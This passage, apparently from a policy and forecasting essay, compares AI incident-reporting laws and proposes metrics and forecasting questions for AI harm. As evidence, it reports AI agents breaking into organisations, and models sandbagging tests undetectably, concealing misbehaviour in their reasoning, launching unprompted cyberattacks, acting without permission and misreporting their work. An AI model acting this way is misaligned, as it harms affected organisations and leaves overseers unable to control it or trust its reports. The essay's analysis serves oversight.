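Reporting laws can reduce this problem by holding every company to the same rules. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both cover the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with a similar law in Illinois. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" (Article 55) and for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants (Article 73).

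| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
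| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, on a definition close to California's | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual reports by the office |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No general duty to publish |
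| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same serious incidents | National authorities, usually within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most disruptive cases | No general duty to publish |

Article 73 will have little effect until the Act's main rules for high-risk systems apply.

California's threshold is much higher than the one public databases use. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that supporters of tighter regulation want a lower threshold so that the law covers more cases like the 2026 break-ins, which killed and injured nobody. Some of those cases might qualify as deception of the developer, but that category excludes deception in tests designed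 to provoke it, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's first annual summary could therefore list few or no critical incidents for a year in which agents broke into several organisations.

Companies have some reason to comply, because California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Even if they complied, analysts would have too little data, because the state combines and anonymises the reports before publishing them and the law exempts the originals from public-records requests. If the summary gave only a yearly total, outside analysts could not calculate a rate for any company or tell whether an earlier type of failure had returned.

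### The 84-day delay

A reporting deadline also doesn't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed. In the Medicare portal breach, OpenAI's agents opened both public and non-public files, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, Services Australia. If that period began on the day of the breach, 18 June, the notice came on about 10 September. The public learned of the breach two weeks later, when Australia's prime minister announced it.

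Such a delay includes the time before the company discovers the breach and the time it then takes to report it. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 15 August, for example, detection would account for 58 of the 84 days and notification for 26. A 15-day deadline starting at discovery would have saved 11 days. Catching the breach on the day it happened and still taking 26 days to report it would have saved 58. Companies should therefore report the dates of occurrence, discovery and notification separately. A shorter gap between occurrence and discovery would show that monitoring had improved, even if the number of reports went up.

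### California's proposed changes

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for strengthening the state's law. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand the range of incidents that companies report. In a September order, Newsom had asked for ways to include loss-of-control incidents like the recent hackings.

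The recommendations would also change who checks the companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Auditors would need state licences and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that the experts want the state to consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies hire them. Having the state assign auditors would address the pressure Saurous described.

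Regulators would learn much more from these changes about how often agents escape control. The changes would help less with the other harms in the incident record, because the recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and leave out automated discrimination and threats to children's mental health. The recommendations have no legal force yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on "full incident reporting".

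### The least data that would be enough

Companies wouldn't have to publish their logs for outsiders to calculate the four indicators. A short quarterly report would be enough:

| Indicator | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Exposure-adjusted incident rate | Conversations and agent-hours by broad type of use; confirmed incidents for each type; the estimated share of incidents that its monitoring finds |
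| Recurrence | The failure type of each incident, and the dates on which it occurred, the company discovered it and engineers fixed it |
| Attack cost | The time and money outside experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for each model, once with fixed tools and once with the best current tools |
| Tail severity | The loss from each incident, in bands that each cover a factor of ten, with losses from one cause added together |

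A company could estimate the share of incidents its monitoring detects by planting records of known failures in its logs and counting how many its searches find. It would have to keep the planted records secret from the people who design the searches.

Suppose a company reports 40 million agent-hours in a quarter and 60 incidents, 12 of them recurrences, and its monitoring finds 75% of cases. Dividing both counts by 0.75 gives estimated totals of 80 incidents and 16 recurrences, or 2 incidents and 0.4 recurrences per million agent-hours. If 20 incidents cost more than $100,000 and 4 of those cost more than $1 million, the tail exponent α is roughly log10(20/4), or 0.7. A reliable estimate of α would require several quarters of data with the same definitions. The experts' results give the attack cost directly.

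An outside auditor would have to check a sample of the company's records, because the company could otherwise improve its figures by counting fewer events as incidents.

### Reasons for withholding data

Usage figures can reveal to competitors which products are growing, but a company could show the trend in its incident rate by publishing a usage index instead. If the index rises from 100 to 300 while incidents rise from 50 to 75, incidents per use have halved, whatever the actual usage is. Comparing companies would still require actual usage figures or an auditor with access to them.

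Details of attacks are more dangerous to publish, because novices could copy them. A company can report how many hours an expert needed to break its model without describing the method. Attackers can still compare these figures to find the model that is easiest to break, so the company could wait to report the hours until it has blocked the attack.

Investigations also take time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledging that the company had been slower than it would have liked. He said it was trying to balance transparency with understanding an enormous volume of agent logs and working with the organisations affected. This is a good reason to delay a full account of an incident, but a weaker one for withholding a provisional count that the company could correct later.

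Cost is another objection. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that SB 53 would make developers spend significant time and money preparing for hypothetical risks. This objection applies less to counting incidents that have already happened, although a small developer might struggle to search millions of transcripts.

Companies may also fear that a candid report will be used against them in court, particularly now that California is suing OpenAI over its agents' attacks. The US reduces a similar fear among pilots by letting them report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them promptly. An equivalent for AI could limit fines for incidents that companies report themselves, while leaving victims free to sue.

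## How far the indicators together should move a forecast

A forecaster can combine the four indicators by multiplying the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each:

new odds = old odds × LR(incident rate) × LR(recurrence) × LR(attack cost) × LR(severity)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the incident rate has fallen and attacks have become more expensive, but reported failures keep returning. Nobody knows whether the worst events are getting worse. The forecaster starts at even odds:

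| Observation | Probability under learning-curve forecast | Probability under software-like forecast | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in learning-curve forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident rate falls | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 67% |
| Reported failures recur | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 40% |
| Attack cost rises | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3/2 | 50% |
| Severity unknown | | | 1 | 50% |

The ratios multiply to 2 × 1/3 × 3/2 × 1 = 1, so the forecaster ends at even odds again. That result is sensitive to the individual judgments. If the ratio for recurrence were 1/2 instead of 1/3, confidence would end at 60%, and if it were 1/5, confidence would end at 38%. Forecasters should give a range for each ratio.

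An unknown indicator has a ratio of 1 only if the data are missing for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. One such reason is the rule Mengesha and colleagues recommend, which is to abstain when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. But companies might also withhold data because their losses are bad. If the probability of this were 0.4 under the learning-curve forecast and 0.6 under the other, the ratio would be 2/3, and a forecaster who gave the learning-curve forecast 50% would lower it to 40%.

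### Results that share a source

Multiplying the indicators' likelihood ratios is valid only if, under each forecast, knowing one result wouldn't change the probability of the others. Results from the same disclosure often don't meet this condition.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, resists prompt injection better, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

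Multiplying these results as separate evidence about accidents, attacks and repeated failures could move a forecast too far, because OpenAI trained the model, ran the tests and chose what to publish. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning and, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. If Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, all the results could look good for that same reason.

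Suppose three favourable results each have a probability of 0.8 under the learning-curve forecast and 0.4 under the software-like forecast, provided the tests are sound. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 89% confidence from even odds. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the model recognises the tests and passes all three under either forecast. The combined ratio becomes

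(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8³) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4³) = 2.4

and confidence rises only to 71%. Forecasters should therefore give one ratio to the whole disclosure. OpenAI added a similar caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Tests by other organisations can expose a bias that a developer's own tests share. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra launched unprompted cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI and OpenAI used different tests, so both sets of results can be right. But a forecaster who had multiplied OpenAI's results together as if they were independent would have been too confident that Astra stays within its limits.

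The indicators also overlap when the data come from different sources, because a recurrence is itself an incident. If a company has 100 incidents, 40 of them recurrences, and then halves the recurrences while use stays the same, its incident rate falls by 20%. Counting both falls as evidence would count the same 20 avoided incidents twice. The analyst can instead calculate one rate for first-time failures and another for recurrences. Where a clean split isn't possible, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

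LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

If attacks become more expensive, we should expect fewer of them under both forecasts, so a fall in successful attacks adds less evidence than it would alone.

### Accidents fall but attacks do not

Suppose accidents with an AI service fall from 8 to 4 per million uses while successful attacks stay at 2. The overall rate drops by 40%, from 10 to 6. The learning-curve forecast becomes more likely for accidents and the software-like forecast becomes more likely for attacks, so the forecaster needs separate odds for accidents and attacks rather than a third forecast. If these trends continued, the overall rate would level off near 2. Someone who saw only the total might think the service was as safe as it could get, although nobody had learned to prevent the attacks.

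Reported incidents may show such a split beginning. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. But these are shares of reported incidents, not rates, so the second could have fallen simply because intentional incidents became more common.

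### A new model undoes the improvement

Under the software-like forecast, the incident rate climbs back when a new model arrives. A rise at launch isn't enough to confirm this, because the rate may still be lower than it was at the previous launch. In this invented example, the figures are incidents per million uses:

| Model | First three months | Last three months |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 |
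| Second | 8 | 4 |
| Third | 6.4 | 3.2 |

Each launch raises the rate by 60%, but each model starts at a rate 20% below its predecessor's starting rate. This pattern supports the learning-curve forecast. If every model started at 10, the pattern would support the software-like forecast. Analysts should therefore compare models at the same age. Yearly totals can hide the pattern, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a single period.

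Evidence from one new model can be ambiguous, as OpenAI's November release shows. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want) but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also adjusted what the model refuses after seeing its resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The results are weak evidence for the software-like forecast, since they cover only one change of model and OpenAI partly corrected the jailbreak problem before release.

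If successive models instead started at 10, 12 and 14.4, the forecaster would need a third forecast, in which harm per use rises with capability. Likelihood ratios between two forecasts can't show that both are poor. Suppose this rise had a probability of 1% under the learning-curve forecast and 4% under a software-like forecast with a flat long-run rate. A forecaster who started with even odds would end with 80% confidence in the software-like forecast, even though the rise was unlikely under both. If the forecaster had started with 10% on the third forecast and 45% on each of the others, and the rise had a probability of 50% under the third, they would end with 69% on the third forecast and 25% on the software-like one.

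### A company withholds a risky model

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model had regressed in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

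Decisions like this can lower an incident rate without making any model safer. Suppose a company's ordinary models cause 2 incidents per million uses. One year it also releases a risky model that causes 20 per million and accounts for 10% of use, which brings the overall rate to 3.8. The next year it builds an equally risky model but withholds it, and the rate falls 47%, back to 2. Withholding the model prevents harm, but the company is still building models that are just as dangerous.

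Defenders of the learning-curve forecast could reply that aviation also became safer by keeping unsafe designs out of service. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements for stronger evidence of good behaviour during training and for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI says these requirements slow releases. Its tests found the problems with GPT-6.1 before customers could encounter them.

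I'd give the cancellation a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a new model that behaves worse than its predecessor is more likely under the software-like forecast, while a company that catches the problem in time is more likely under the learning-curve forecast. To interpret this case, we need data on whether later models have the same flaws, not a third forecast.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the first successor to GPT-6.1, doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI released it nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 tends to leave out known obstacles, which resembles the honesty problem in GPT-6.1. But OpenAI compared it with GPT-6, so it could still be more honest than GPT-6.1.

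Withholding a model doesn't end all exposure to it either. Mint reports that many of the publicly known agent incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Analysts should therefore calculate a separate incident rate for internal use. If they divided all incidents by customers' use alone, a year of heavy internal testing could look like a decline in the safety of released products.

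Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access. This could be a lasting repair, unlike cancelling one release, because it could prevent break-ins during the training of every later model. If break-ins per training run fell and stayed low, the learning-curve forecast would become more likely for that domain, even if the models were just as inclined to attempt them. The measure wouldn't prevent break-ins by customers' agents that need the internet to do their jobs.

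### Incidents become rarer but worse

In the earlier example of a company that gave its agents more access, incidents halved but expected losses rose from 200 million to 300 million a year. Which forecast gains depends on exposure, because

harm per use = incidents per use × mean loss per incident

If use stayed the same, harm per use rose by 50%, and the learning-curve forecast becomes less likely despite the lower incident rate. If use doubled, harm per use fell by 25%, and the forecast becomes slightly more likely. This comparison doesn't work when α, the tail exponent of the loss distribution, is 1 or less, because the mean loss is then infinite.

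If the incident rate and α both keep falling, neither of the original forecasts fits well, and a third forecast, of rarer but worse incidents, is useful. This third forecast calls for different precautions, such as limits on what an agent can do without approval, because preventing small incidents would leave most of the expected loss in place.

### Fixing the test in advance

These cases leave room for people to choose an interpretation after seeing the results. To prevent that, defenders of both forecasts could agree on a test beforehand. One for coding agents might look like this:

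| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Coding agents used by one company's customers, with accidents and attacks scored separately |
| Denominator | Agent-hours, by type of task |
| Failure types | Deleting data against instructions; entering a system without authorization; giving a false account of completed work |
| Attacker budget | 40 hours of expert time and $10,000 of computing, with both fixed and current tools |
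| Severity scale | Losses above $10,000, in bands that each cover a factor of ten |
| Period | 2027 compared with 2029, using the data available 12 months after each year ends |

Both years need the same 12-month wait because late reports change old totals. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) includes this warning about AI Incident Database counts.

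The two sides also have to agree on what would count against each forecast. Suppose cumulative exposure grows tenfold between the two years. A learning curve with b of at least 0.3 would then cut the accident rate by half or more. They might assign these probabilities:

| Change in accident rate | Under learning-curve forecast | Under software-like forecast | Ratio | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
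| Falls by at least 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 83% |
| Falls by 20–50% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Falls by less than 20%, or rises | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 20% |

The probabilities that each forecast assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to 1, so neither side can claim that every outcome supports it. With at least 33 accidents in each year, the analyst would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the accident rate. A fall should count as lasting only if the rate stays down after later model releases.

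The other indicators need thresholds too. For attack cost, the learning-curve forecast could lose support if experts with current tools broke three successive models in under an hour each, and the software-like forecast could lose support if they broke none of them within the full budget. The learning-curve forecast could also lose support if the recurrence rate for the named failure types didn't fall, or if α, for severity, fell by an agreed amount.

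### Two questions for forecasters

Forecasting platforms already ask about AI harm, but the closest questions don't separate the two forecasts well. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked how many healthcare cases the OECD would record from February to May 2026. The total for those months had risen from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025, and forecasters put a 72.5% chance on a result between 105 and 134. We would learn little about safety from a correct answer, because the question doesn't adjust for how much hospitals use AI. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but news volume doesn't measure use either.

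In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 135 forecasters gave a 75% chance of a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Because AI use is growing quickly, such an event could be likely under both the learning-curve forecast and the stalling forecast. If its probability were 70% under the first and 85% under the second, its occurrence would lower confidence in the learning-curve forecast only from 50% to 45%. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus seem to have few or no questions about harm per unit of use.

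A better question could use data that Waymo already publishes: **From July 2026 to June 2028, will Waymo's driverless cars have at least 88% fewer injury crashes per mile than its human benchmark?** Forecasters could resolve it by taking Waymo's total crashes and the total expected of human drivers through June 2028, then subtracting the matching totals through June 2026. The reduction through June 2026 was 82%. If cumulative mileage quadruples by mid-2028, a learning curve with b = 0.32 would imply a reduction of about 91% over the new miles, while no further learning would leave it near 82%. The question should be void if Waymo stops publishing comparable figures. The answer would apply to robotaxis, not to chatbots or agents.

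The other question could use the annual summaries that California must publish under SB 53: **Will the number of critical safety incidents in California's summaries fall by at least 70% from 2027 to 2028?** Use of frontier AI will probably grow, so a fall in the count would suggest a lower rate, unless companies had become less likely to find or report incidents. The question should be void if there are fewer than 10 incidents in 2027 or the legal definition changes. Even a fall from 10 to 3 would be modest evidence, because chance would produce a split at least that favourable about 5% of the time if the underlying number hadn't changed.

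California's current definition of an incident is so narrow that there may well be fewer than 10. If legislators adopt the broader reporting that Newsom's experts recommend, forecasters should restart the comparison with the first full year under the new rules.
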